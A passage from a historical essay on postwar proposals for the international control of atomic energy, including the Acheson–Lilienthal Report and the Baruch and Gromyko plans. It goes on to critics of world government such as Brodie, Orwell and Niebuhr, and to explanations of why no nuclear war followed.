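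In *One World or None*, Szilard addressed enforcement by proposing that independent scientists monitor armaments. Scientists were an obvious choice because they could recognize a disguised plant that a soldier or diplomat might miss. But the scheme depended on finding enough scientists and on governments allowing inspections.

Inspection was also central to the first detailed American plan, which Bush wrote in November 1945. He proposed that countries first share basic science, then admit United Nations inspectors while gradually exchanging information about raw materials and plants. At the end, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The United States presented a version of this plan to the Soviet government in Moscow that December, and Stalin agreed to create the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The United States then had to decide what to propose to the commission.

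### Why inspection alone would fail

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee passed it to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, and the other three were senior executives of industrial companies. The consultants visited the plants and laboratories and worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. They had expected only to list the alternatives with their strengths and limitations, but they agreed unanimously on a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) described the plan in 61 pages and soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

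The consultants began with inspection and decided that it could not work alone, mainly because making atomic power and making bombs involve many of the same steps. If a treaty allowed reactors but forbade bombs, a reactor making plutonium for a bomb might look exactly like one making it as a by-product of power. An inspector would therefore have to find out what the government intended to do with the plutonium. Other governments would worry that this government might break its word, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

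Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else would.

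Barnard and colleagues also thought that good scientists would not want the job, and that pure police work of this kind might attract the sort of man who had once joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. They still considered inspection vital, but wanted to make it much easier by changing what inspectors had to look for.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants started with uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield a bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants believed that rich deposits of either occurred only in special geological conditions, so an international body would have a limited number of places to survey and control.

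The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on these activities. Everything else would remain open to governments and private organizations, with licences and light supervision where necessary.

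| Reserved for the Authority | Open to states and their citizens |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium-235 | Small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Power reactors using fuel leased from the Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | Nearly all other research |

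The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel for national reactors. Those plants would also produce power as a by-product, about one kilowatt for every kilowatt that states generated, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

The plan's least reliable part was denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope (a heavier or lighter form of the same element) so that it would still produce power but would not explode. A state that wanted a bomb would then need a complex plant to remove the added isotope. The consultants estimated that a government seizing the denatured fuel from one of its own power reactors might take two or three years to make a few bombs. They admitted that new methods could change this.

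Other scientists soon objected. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued twelve days after the plan became public, announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had convened leading project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing provided. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out, and they think people could have foreseen this at the time. They are right about plutonium. The consultants' claim holds up better for uranium, because uranium diluted with enough uranium-238 is useless for a practical bomb until someone enriches it again.

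### Why an international body should own the plants

International ownership was meant to solve the problem that had defeated inspection, the need to prove what a government intended. If the Authority alone may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine is breaking the law, whatever he plans to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light". An inspector would only have to show that a government was running a mine, a reactor or an enrichment plant that should not exist.

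A government might still hide a single mine, but to build enough bombs to threaten anyone, it would have to hide every step from the mine to the weapon. The consultants thought that an effort this large "should be impossible to hide". The Soviet programme was huge, yet its test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. This only partly tests the consultants' claim, because the Americans were watching a closed country from outside, while the Authority's geologists would have worked inside it. If the geologists suspected something in a place they had no right to enter, the Authority could have asked an international court to request access.

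Ownership had other advantages. An agency that designed reactors, looked for ore and did its own research on explosives would know about new methods of making bombs as early as anyone else, and it would attract good scientists by offering them interesting work. Its engineers would learn a good deal about a country's atomic industry merely by working alongside it. The agency would also remove a cause of conflict, because states could no longer compete lawfully for uranium, which the consultants expected them to fight over more fiercely than oil.

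### What a seizure would do

A government could always send soldiers into an international plant on its own territory. Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could stop it, and wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". They relied instead on the Authority spreading its mines, reactors and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs.

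Other states would take the seizure itself as proof of a warlike purpose, since it could have no innocent explanation. The aggressor would have plants and material but no finished bombs, and would need time to make some. To lengthen that time, the Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it could, and denatured or diluted where possible. While the aggressor was making bombs, other states could act against it, alone or together, or take over their own plants and begin arming.

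So the plan's last protection against cheating was that all states would start racing to build bombs at about the same time. This was better than a world in which one state might attack without warning, but if a strong state was determined enough to leave, the plan would still end in the arms race it was meant to prevent. The consultants claimed only that the system would provide "a great measure of security against surprise attack".

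### How close the plan came to world government

The Authority would have made rules about mines, plants and research that legally bound every government. Making binding law is one of the two powers that define a world government, but the Authority would have had it only over atomic energy. It would not have had the other power, control of the decisive armed force.

In a June 1946 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Oppenheimer openly described the plan as a world government for atomic energy alone, a field in which states would renounce their sovereignty, international law would apply, and no country would have a legal veto. He also agreed that permanent peace would require a general world government. He seems to have differed from Einstein mainly about where to start. The plan he helped write was meant to show governments that they could run one dangerous industry together,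 and he and his fellow consultants hoped it contained "seeds" of wider cooperation that might eventually end war.

A supporter of the plan could therefore believe that control of the bomb would be enough for survival, and that states could keep the rest of their sovereignty for good. Another could believe that control would only allow time to build something stronger. The negotiations never got far enough for supporters to have to choose.

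### The Baruch Plan and the Gromyko Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present American policy at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. He shifted some of the mining and refining from the Authority to private industry. He also added punishments and insisted that no country be able to veto them.

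He presented the result in June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed most of it.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto | No veto in the Security Council on atomic matters | The veto applies to all atomic matters |
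| What comes first | A survey of resources, including Soviet ones; the United States gives up its bombs last | States destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Supervision | An Authority owns or manages dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | Two committees under the Security Council, one to exchange information and one to see that states comply |

The negotiators spent much of their time arguing about the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. Acheson and Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other states would have to decide whether to go to war with it. They could start that war despite a veto, and winning a vote in the Security Council would not make it easier to fight. Baruch had nevertheless told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

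Abolishing the veto looked more threatening to Moscow because the United States and its allies dominated the Security Council. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, an essay on whether preventing nuclear war requires a world state, points out that the Soviet Union already had an atomic project and that each government knew the other knew about it. Accepting Baruch's terms would have exposed the Soviet Union to immediate sanctions that Stalin could not veto.

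The Gromyko Plan was no easier for the other side to accept. It required the United States to destroy its atomic bombs, the only ones in the world, within three months, in return for a promise that nobody else would make any. Each government would have been responsible for punishing its own violations. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government never expected the plan to succeed and proposed it for propaganda, and perhaps also to learn about the American programme.

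### Why neither side would move first

Each government risked losing something it could not easily recover. The Soviet Union had no bombs to give up, but it had secrets. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. A map of its mines and laboratories could also guide American bombers. Wide-ranging inspection might also weaken Stalin's hold on the country. The physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would probably be American in reality.

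The United States feared giving up the bomb before international controls were in place. Its army had shrunk since the war and could not have defended Western Europe, so many officials thought only the bomb would stop a Soviet invasion. They also worried that sharing information would help a rival. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first discussions might save an advanced country as much as a year of a five-year effort to build a bomb.

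The consultants tried to calm American fears by spreading the transfer over several years. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, and finally research on explosives. They did not say when the United States had to stop making bombs. If the plan collapsed partway, Barnard and colleagues wrote, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". This was a good argument in Washington, but it implied that the Soviet Union would be at a disadvantage throughout. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, made the same complaint about the Baruch Plan, asking why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

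The United States would have been trading bombs for Soviet secrets, and there was no obvious way to decide how many bombs the secrets were worth. Equal arsenals would have made a trade easier, because both sides could have given up the same number of bombs on the same day. Inspection was also hard to agree on. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet Union would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the United States as a threat to its existence.

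The American Joint Chiefs of Staff took the strictest view of the assurance they would need. Craig reports that they thought even a "99% guarantee" that the other side was not cheating would not be good enough in the atomic age. This standard makes more sense for complete disarmament, because ten hidden bombs could decide a war if no other country had any, but would hardly matter against an arsenal of a thousand. The reward for cheating therefore increases as other countries disarm, so an agreement to abolish bombs needs much better inspection than one that leaves large arsenals in place, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty later did.

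Whether 99 per cent is enough also depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Let *c* be the probability that the other side keeps secret bombs, and *D* the loss to a disarmed country facing them. As in the argument for Russell's ultimatum, let *p* be the probability of an atomic war if nobody acts, and *L* the loss from it. Ignoring wars that control would fail to prevent for other reasons, a country is better off accepting control when *c* × *D* is less than *p* × *L*. With a 99 per cent guarantee, *c* is 0.01. If *D* and *L* are equal, control is better whenever *p* is above one per cent.

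The scientists thought that probability was far higher than one per cent, so by this reasoning they should have accepted the guarantee. To refuse it, the Joint Chiefs had to believe either that an atomic war was very unlikely or that facing a secret arsenal with no bombs of their own was much worse than fighting an atomic war with them. Many officials seem to have believed both. Zaidi and Dafoe find that hard-headed American policymakers did not consider an arms race particularly dangerous, at least compared with making their own country vulnerable. The scientists and the Joint Chiefs could therefore have agreed on exactly how well inspection would work and still have disagreed about whether to rely on it.

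### Why the negotiations failed

In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was generally understood as a refusal.

Many historians think that Stalin would have refused any plan. He committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Craig writes that Stalin would not have agreed to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report "in a million years". Forty years after the events, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. This was a late recollection, and Stalin had left his diplomats little say in atomic policy, but it fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either.

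The American terms would probably have been enough to prevent an agreement too. Baruch and his advisers offered what they thought the United States could safely concede, and they preferred no agreement to a worse one because they expected to stay far ahead in atomic weapons for decades. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda value. According to Craig, even the milder plan that Baruch had rewritten was too risky for Truman and his main advisers, because the Soviet Union might secretly build a bomb while the United States was handing over its own. Better terms would not have changed the result if Stalin would have refused any plan, but the case that he would have is indirect, since nobody offered him one under which both sides took similar risks at the same time.

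Secrecy made American officials less worried about an arms race than they should have been. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He was confident partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. He would not tell others about this, so they could not check his reasoning. Truman adopted his view and, expecting to keep the monopoly for twenty years, had little reason to trade it for a risky experiment in international control.

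News of Soviet atomic spying broke in February 1946, while Lilienthal's group was at work. Support for international control fell sharply, even though the spying had shown that secrecy was not protecting the monopoly, as the scientists had been saying for months. Still, it was reasonable to expect that a government that had stolen secrets from an ally might also cheat on a treaty. Craig treats the spying as a major reason for the American retreat, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians disagree about how much it affected policy.

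Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to prevent an agreement. Better-informed officials and a more tactful negotiator would still have faced Stalin, the lack of trust, and the problem of who should go first. They think success would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 and his successors were more accommodating, or one in which the two countries were equally strong.

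Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion is persuasive about the two governments' basic positions. Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably enough to prevent an agreement, and so was the American refusal to disarm without near-perfect verification. The case is weaker for secrecy and espionage, which seem to have reinforced these positions but would not have caused the failure alone. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

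Craig concludes from the failure that neither government would have disarmed permanently under anything weaker than a world government with a monopoly of force, because nothing weaker could guarantee that the other side had disarmed too. The main argument for international control had been that states would accept it because it asked less of them than world government, but it also protected them less if someone cheated. A world government might have solved that problem, but deciding who would run it would have been even harder. Craig accepts this, writing that states will not submit to a world government that one of them effectively dominates.

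Some of the plan's strongest supporters gave up soon after the vote. By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer had decided that nobody could negotiate with the Soviet Union on the subject, and he met Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

In June 1950 Bohr sent an open letter to the United Nations that made public parts of what he had written for Roosevelt six years earlier. He now put less emphasis on systems for controlling atomic energy and more on what he called an "open world", in which people and information could move freely between countries. He thought that states would not trust any system of control until they could see what was happening inside one another's borders. The Korean War began about two weeks later, and the letter had little effect.

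## The case against: deterrence and the critics of world government

By 1946 several well-informed writers had rejected the campaign's conclusion while accepting most of its premises. They agreed that other countries would soon have the bomb, that no defence would stop it and that an atomic war would be ruinous. But some thought armed states could be kept from fighting without a world government, others thought no one could create such a government, and a few thought both.

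The argument over world government began before the atomic bomb. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, recalled that the American peace movement had united in the summer of 1945 behind the United Nations Charter, which the Senate approved by 89 votes to 2. After Hiroshima, he wrote, the old arguments resumed more sharply. Soon after Japan surrendered, TIME quoted one sceptic who deplored the view that people must "either immediately constitute a superstate or the whole world will blow up". Bernard Brodie, a young strategist at Yale, made a similar complaint in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), writing that supporters of world government argued on an "or else" basis that "permits no question of feasibility".

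### Retaliation instead of defence

Many people who thought about the bomb in 1945 believed it favoured whoever attacked first. Oppenheimer called it "a weapon for aggressors" and said that surprise and terror were as much a part of it as the fissionable nuclei. If he was right, two atomic powers would each have a strong reason to strike before the other, and peace between them could hardly last.

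The economist Jacob Viner disagreed. In November 1945 he read a paper, *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, at a joint meeting of the American Philosophical Society and the National Academy of Sciences. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Urey also contributed papers, which appeared together as the *Symposium on Atomic Energy and its Implications*. According to a Stanford University outline of Viner's paper, he thought no country would keep all its atomic forces in one place, so an attacker could destroy its rival's cities by surprise and still lose its own some hours later.

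Brodie credited Viner with this idea and developed it in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers et al., 1946), a book he wrote with four Yale colleagues. *The Absolute Weapon* circulated in draft in February 1946. One surviving copy belonged to General Dwight Eisenhower, then head of the U.S. Army, so the argument had reached at least one person who would have to act on it.

Brodie pointed out that Oppenheimer's remark assumed an attacker with no need to fear retaliation. Attacking is worse than staying at peace whenever the loss from retaliation, multiplied by its probability, is greater than the gain from destroying the rival. If the loss would be twenty times the gain, any probability above 5 per cent makes attacking the worse choice. Brodie did not use a formula, but he argued that a good chance of retaliation would deter an attacker, as would even the belief that there was a good chance,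 because "the prediction is more important than the fact".

Brodie used one of the campaigners' own premises against them. He agreed that no defence could save a country's cities, but argued that the attacker's cities were just as exposed. To deter an attack, a government needs only a few of its own bombs to get through, so a defence would have to stop nearly every one.

A government that expects an attack whatever it does may choose to strike first if it can destroy most of the enemy's bombs before they leave the ground. Deterrence is therefore most reliable when neither side can do that, and the safety of a retaliatory force matters more than its size. Brodie thought it would make relatively little difference if one side had more bombs than the other.

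He concluded that the military had existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

### What deterrence demanded

Brodie wrote that the bomb would encourage aggression if a country could use it without fear of substantial retaliation. His argument that the bomb could keep the peace therefore depended on a long list of preparations, few of which anyone had made in 1946.

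Deterrence required more than one power to have the bomb. He expected the American monopoly to end soon, but he also worried that one state might gain a hidden monopoly by breaking an agreement to ban the weapon. He thought this would be one of the most disastrous situations imaginable, and he wanted any system of control to have safeguards that were "practically 100 per cent" effective. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff applied a similar standard.

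The retaliatory force had to survive the attack. Brodie wanted to spread it over many large, remote reservations, with its own communications system and with the bombs and their carriers underground where possible. The force could not depend on the cities for supplies or stop to help their survivors. A fleet carrying atomic bombs might also help, because an enemy would have trouble finding it at sea. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to land troops at all of the reservations almost at once, which Brodie thought would be extremely hard against a country that had prepared for it.

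Brodie also wanted the commander of this force to have enough independence to retaliate once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the nation's leaders might already be dead. An enemy would then gain little by destroying Washington. But this independence would also have allowed an officer to start an atomic exchange if he was mistakenly certain of an attack, a danger that Brodie did not discuss.

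Finally, governments had to understand what retaliation would do to them. In the 1930s people had dreaded war perhaps more than ever before, but Hitler had still started one. Brodie blamed irresponsible dictators and their belief, shared by their general staffs, that aggression would succeed with little loss. He could not rule out such rulers in future, but he hoped their military advisers, at least, would know better.

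He was less confident about his own country's officers. Before Pearl Harbor, American admirals had insisted that aircraft were no great threat to battleships, yet they had not given the ships enough anti-aircraft guns to make this true. The military leaders of 1946 still planned to build up their forces after a war began, although an atomic attack might destroy the factories they would need.

Brodie rejected the most drastic proposal for protecting the population, which was to break up the cities. Some planners wanted to rebuild them as long ribbons or scattered clusters, which some of them estimated would cost $300 billion. He replied that if an enemy needed three bombs instead of one to destroy a ribbon city, it would make two more. He preferred to move a few essential war industries out of the cities and to stop keeping the president, all his successors and the top commanders in one place.

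His argument, like that of the campaigners, was a forecast. In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had anything like the force he described, although both later built second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. He was wrong about how far the build-up would go. When critics warned of attacks with 15,000 bombs, he answered that the world would hardly tolerate stockpiles of that size. By 1960 the United States alone had more than 18,000 weapons.

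### The limits of Brodie's confidence

Brodie did not claim that deterrence would always be enough. He feared that an aggressor might exploit other countries' dread of atomic war to blackmail them, as Hitler had exploited their dread of ordinary war, and take one weak neighbour after another until the great powers could no longer avoid fighting. Each side would then fear that the other might use the bomb at any moment, and this fear could lead one of them to use it first.

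He also wrote that he had no illusions about a purely military solution. He thought it was too early to say that international control would fail, especially since the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had just been well received. He saw retaliation as something the United States could arrange by itself while it sought agreements that depended on other governments.

Viner put more weight on diplomacy. He thought world government would remain unlikely while two states dominated the world, because neither would give up its vital interests. Power would first have to be more evenly spread. He put his hopes in conciliation between the great powers and in support for the United Nations, whose economic and social work might in time create some sense of community.

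The two men disagreed about small countries. Viner thought that a small state able to make atomic bombs would regain some importance, because a great power could not conquer it without suffering heavy damage. Brodie doubted that such a state would dare to threaten a neighbour that was sure to overrun it. He expected most small countries to give in, as Denmark had to Germany within hours in 1940. Accepting deterrence between two great powers therefore did not settle what would happen as more countries acquired the bomb.

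### Orwell's "peace that is no peace"

The English writer George Orwell predicted an armed standoff before Viner presented his paper. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the London weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, Orwell began by asking how hard the bomb was to make, a question he thought newspapers had neglected.

George Orwell believed that cheap, simple weapons helped ordinary people and that costly ones helped strong states. Almost any workshop could make a musket, and he thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. But only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build the bomb, so he expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world and, most likely, to agree tacitly never to use it against one another. They would live in a permanent "cold war", a term that soon became the usual name for the rivalry between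 the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Orwell's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two or three super-states divide the world between them | Two led rival blocs for about four decades, but many countries joined neither, and nine states now have nuclear weapons |
| They never use the bomb against one another | No state has used it in war since 1945 |
| They may use it, or threaten to, against people who cannot retaliate | Nuclear states made such threats but did not carry them out |
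| Large-scale wars probably come to an end | The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a full-scale war with each other, but wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions |
| Subject peoples lose all power to revolt, and little can upset the balance | Most colonies became independent, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |

Orwell expected the bomb to produce a world "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". He was largely right about the military standoff, because the bomb made it dangerous for the two strongest states to attack each other. But the political stability he expected largely failed to follow. The bomb did not help France keep Algeria or keep the Soviet Communist Party in power.

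His forecast was also less confident than it now looks. He opened the article by remarking how likely everyone was to be blown to pieces within five years. His only explanation for why the tacit agreement would hold was that the super-states would be unable to conquer one another. Viner and Brodie explained it more fully, arguing that each government would expect to lose its own cities.

Orwell thought that civilization might survive the bomb through a standoff, though under conditions hardly worth having. If such a standoff was possible, survival did not require a world government.

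### Niebuhr: no government without a community

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who wrote widely on politics, objected to world government for reasons that did not depend on how the bomb worked. Niebuhr (1942) had already examined the dispute between idealists, who wanted a single government for the world after the war, and realists, who doubted that one was possible. In *World Community and World Government*, an essay from the same decade, he wrote that "governments presuppose community and in turn perfect it", but cannot create it. He thought the world had only a minimal basis for an international community, which people would have to extend before they could form a world government.

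Reinhold Niebuhr gave the argument its best-known form in "The Illusion of World Government", which the American journal *Foreign Affairs* published in April 1949. He wrote that people do not create governments by decree, although a tyrant can sometimes impose one, and that a government has only limited power to hold together the people it rules. Laws and police can deal with a few who disobey, but only if most people already accept the government's authority, out of shared loyalties and habits that take a long time to grow.

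World federalists often cited the American states, which had exchanged a loose league for a federal government in the 1780s. Niebuhr replied that those states had already become a community by fighting a war together against a common enemy. The Constitution promised a "more perfect" union because the states already had a union. Reves's example of kings who ended the wars between barons also gives the federalists little support, since the kings often ended them by conquest, which falls under Niebuhr's exception for tyranny.

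Hutchins and Cousins had hoped that fear of the bomb would unite people as these older loyalties had. Niebuhr disagreed. Peoples had often united because they feared the same enemy, but he knew of no case in which fear of each other had made them a community. He also thought a general fear of destruction was weaker than the fear of destruction by a particular foe. The talks over the Baruch Plan support his view, because the American and Soviet governments both knew what the bomb could do, and each was more afraid of what the other might do with it.

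Niebuhr's argument is weaker if it means that a community has to be complete before it can have common institutions. He accepted that governments "perfect" a community, so institutions and loyalties can grow together. A modest body such as the Atomic Development Authority might have been a way to start. His case is strongest against the plan to found, within a few years, a world government with a monopoly of force.

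### Unattainable and unnecessary

Niebuhr accused the federalists of treating the need for world government as proof that people could create one. That is a mistake, since patients sometimes need a drug that nobody has invented. It is equally a mistake to conclude that world government was unnecessary because people could not create it, since it could have been both necessary and unattainable, in which case civilization was doomed.

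A columnist in The Spectator (December 1947) described a lecture in which Russell acknowledged that many serious people considered world government a Utopian illusion. Russell said he discussed it anyway because "I should rather like the human race to survive." The columnist was unmoved and compared the pleasure of such discussions to watching banks of clouds. Russell's answer explains why evidence that world government was impossible would not have reassured him, but it does not show that world government was possible.

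In 1949 Niebuhr argued mainly that world government was unattainable. He saw some point in working toward a wider community, but he expected the task to occupy people for ages, and the world had to avoid an atomic war in the meantime. The chance of avoiding one depended on the annual hazard, the probability that a nuclear war begins in a given year. That hazard cannot be estimated from his argument about community, so anyone reassured by the argument also needed one like Brodie's to explain why the hazard would be low.

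The two objections also need different evidence. Governments' refusal to give up their sovereignty supports the claim that world government was unattainable at the time, but not the claim that they could survive without it. Brodie's argument, if correct, would count against the claim that world government was necessary, even if one had been easy to set up.

### The Soviet scientists and Einstein

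In November 1947 four leading Soviet scientists published an open letter to Einstein in the Moscow weekly *New Times*. They were the physicist Abram Ioffe, the chemists Alexander Frumkin and Nikolai Semyonov, and Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Einstein had recently urged the United Nations to give its General Assembly more power and to have voters elect the delegates directly.

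The Soviet scientists wrote respectfully of Einstein but called his idea a serious mistake. They saw "world government" as an attractive label for the rule of American business over the rest of the world. The Soviet people had defended their independence against foreign armies after the revolution and again in the war with Germany, they argued, and Einstein was now asking them to give it up voluntarily. They did not believe elections would be free in colonies or in countries where money controlled politics. They thought his suggestion that other countries go ahead without the Soviet Union served those who wanted a new war. They preferred cooperation between sovereign states with different social systems.

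No Soviet scientist could have published the opposite opinion under Stalin. Vavilov's brother, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943. So the letter is little evidence of what its signers privately thought, but it is good evidence of the official position, and that position had some basis. The United States had the only atomic bombs and could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. Burnham had just published his case for a world order under American leadership. Russell had considered a world government that the United States would set up by force. Greenspan, a later director of the project to edit Russell's papers, calls this "an American putsch".

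Einstein's reply appeared with the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948. He said he understood why the Soviet Union, after repeated invasions, wanted to keep to itself. But he rejected the habit of blaming capitalism for every evil, and he found it odd that people who strongly opposed anarchy in economic life should defend it in international politics. He argued that any state insisting on unlimited sovereignty was reserving the right to go to war. He supported world government because he saw no other way to remove the danger of total destruction, and he thought avoiding it had to come before any other aim.

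This answered the scientists' defence of sovereignty, but not their question about who would control the new government. Einstein could honestly deny that he wanted American rule, but he could not promise that the United States, the richest country and the only one with atomic bombs, would not dominate a government it helped to found.

### The fear of a world tyranny

Some people who did not share the Soviet view of capitalism also feared that a world government might become a tyranny. Anyone who captured a national government still faced foreign rivals, and opponents could escape abroad, but neither would be true under a world government with the only powerful army. Niebuhr's argument strengthened this fear, because a government whose people shared few loyalties would have to rely more on force.

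The United World Federalists answered that they wanted a world government with only the powers adequate to prevent war, and that member states would keep the rest. Hutchins's committee wanted to give its world government wider responsibilities, so its draft constitution included courts and a separate official to defend the rights of individuals and minorities. Einstein proposed stationing soldiers in mixed units outside their home countries, which would have made it harder for one nation to take over the common army.

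These safeguards could lower the risk but not remove it, because an army strong enough to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union would be strong enough to coerce anyone, whatever the constitution allowed. A weaker army could not stop a war between the great powers. Einstein had said he feared another war more than a world tyranny, but the choice also depended on how likely war was. Someone who thought war was certain could reasonably accept a considerable risk of tyranny to avoid it, while someone who agreed with Brodie had much less reason to.

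William Fox, who wrote the chapter on international control in *The Absolute Weapon*, thought that governments might come to fear a powerful world authority more than they feared each other. The book presented an alternative in which states could limit their own freedom of action without transferring it to anyone else. Fox wanted members of the United Nations to begin by agreeing to retaliate instantly against an atomic attack. Once other countries had learned to make the bomb, they could agree on small permitted arsenals under close inspection. His plan needed no world army, but it required governments to risk their own cities to punish an attack on another country's.

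## Why no nuclear war followed: the competing explanations

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other. These two facts may have different causes. Fear of retaliation could explain why Washington and Moscow did not attack each other in 1970. It explains much less well why the United States used no atomic bombs in Korea in 1950, when the Soviet Union could hardly have struck an American city.

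The reasons no nuclear war followed also matter for the claim that civilization could not survive without world government. If the great powers would otherwise have fought and some other arrangement stopped them, that arrangement substituted for world government. If they did not want to fight, a world government would have had no war between them to prevent.

### Deterrence and the second-strike force

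Viner and Brodie had argued that a government would not attack if it expected to lose its own cities in return. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later became the best-known defender of this idea. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" that gives states security at a reasonable cost. He thought a small force was enough if it could survive an attack. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review, quotes him as writing that if no state can be confident of disarming another, "force comparisons are irrelevant".

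In 1946 no country had a nuclear force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that building more bombs was not enough to create one. One old atomic bomb, used in a surprise attack, might destroy a great many modern bombers and missiles on the ground. To deter an attack, he wrote, a country had to be able "to strike back in spite of it".

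The United States acquired that ability during the 1960s. In November 1960 the submarine *George Washington* left on its first patrol with sixteen nuclear missiles. From 1962 the air force put Minuteman missiles in underground concrete silos several miles apart, so that one warhead could not destroy two of them. By 1967 the United States had 41 missile submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built similar forces over the following years.

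A surprise attack on these forces looked unpromising because some would probably survive. Suppose 20 submarines are at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each one before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of sinking all 20. In the other 88 per cent of cases, at least one submarine survives, with sixteen missiles. An attack with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 1,000 silos would still leave about 50 missiles on average, and the attacker would have to succeed against the silos and the submarines at the same time. The chances of sinking each submarine may not be independent, however, because a method that reliably tracked one would probably find the others.

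The historical record fits this account well. Craig points out that no state has ever started a war to conquer a nuclear-armed country or overthrow its government. He also writes that between 1958 and 1962 Eisenhower, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev all became obsessed with averting nuclear war. In the most dangerous crisis of those years, over Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy was willing to make concessions. Jervis writes in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the crisis looks more like a compromise and less like an American victory as more evidence comes out.

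The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period "the long peace", meaning only that the great powers had not fought each other. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he asked whether it was stretching things to speak of peace during so many devastating limited wars, revolutions and ethnic conflicts. In the 1980s he gave several reasons besides nuclear weapons why the great powers had not fought, including the simplicity of a world with two great powers and the satellites that let each watch the other.

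Wilson (2024), who wants to abolish nuclear weapons, objects that the record is too short. The 78 years since 1945 are only 1.3 per cent of the roughly 6,000 years in which people have fought wars, and earlier pauses sometimes lasted a century. This is a good reason to doubt that deterrence will work forever, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has worked so far, because most of those 6,000 years are not evidence of how governments behave when war would destroy their own cities. Even so, Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) remarks that Waltz has to be right every time in his long debate with Scott Sagan, who expected accidents and organizational failures and has to be right only once.

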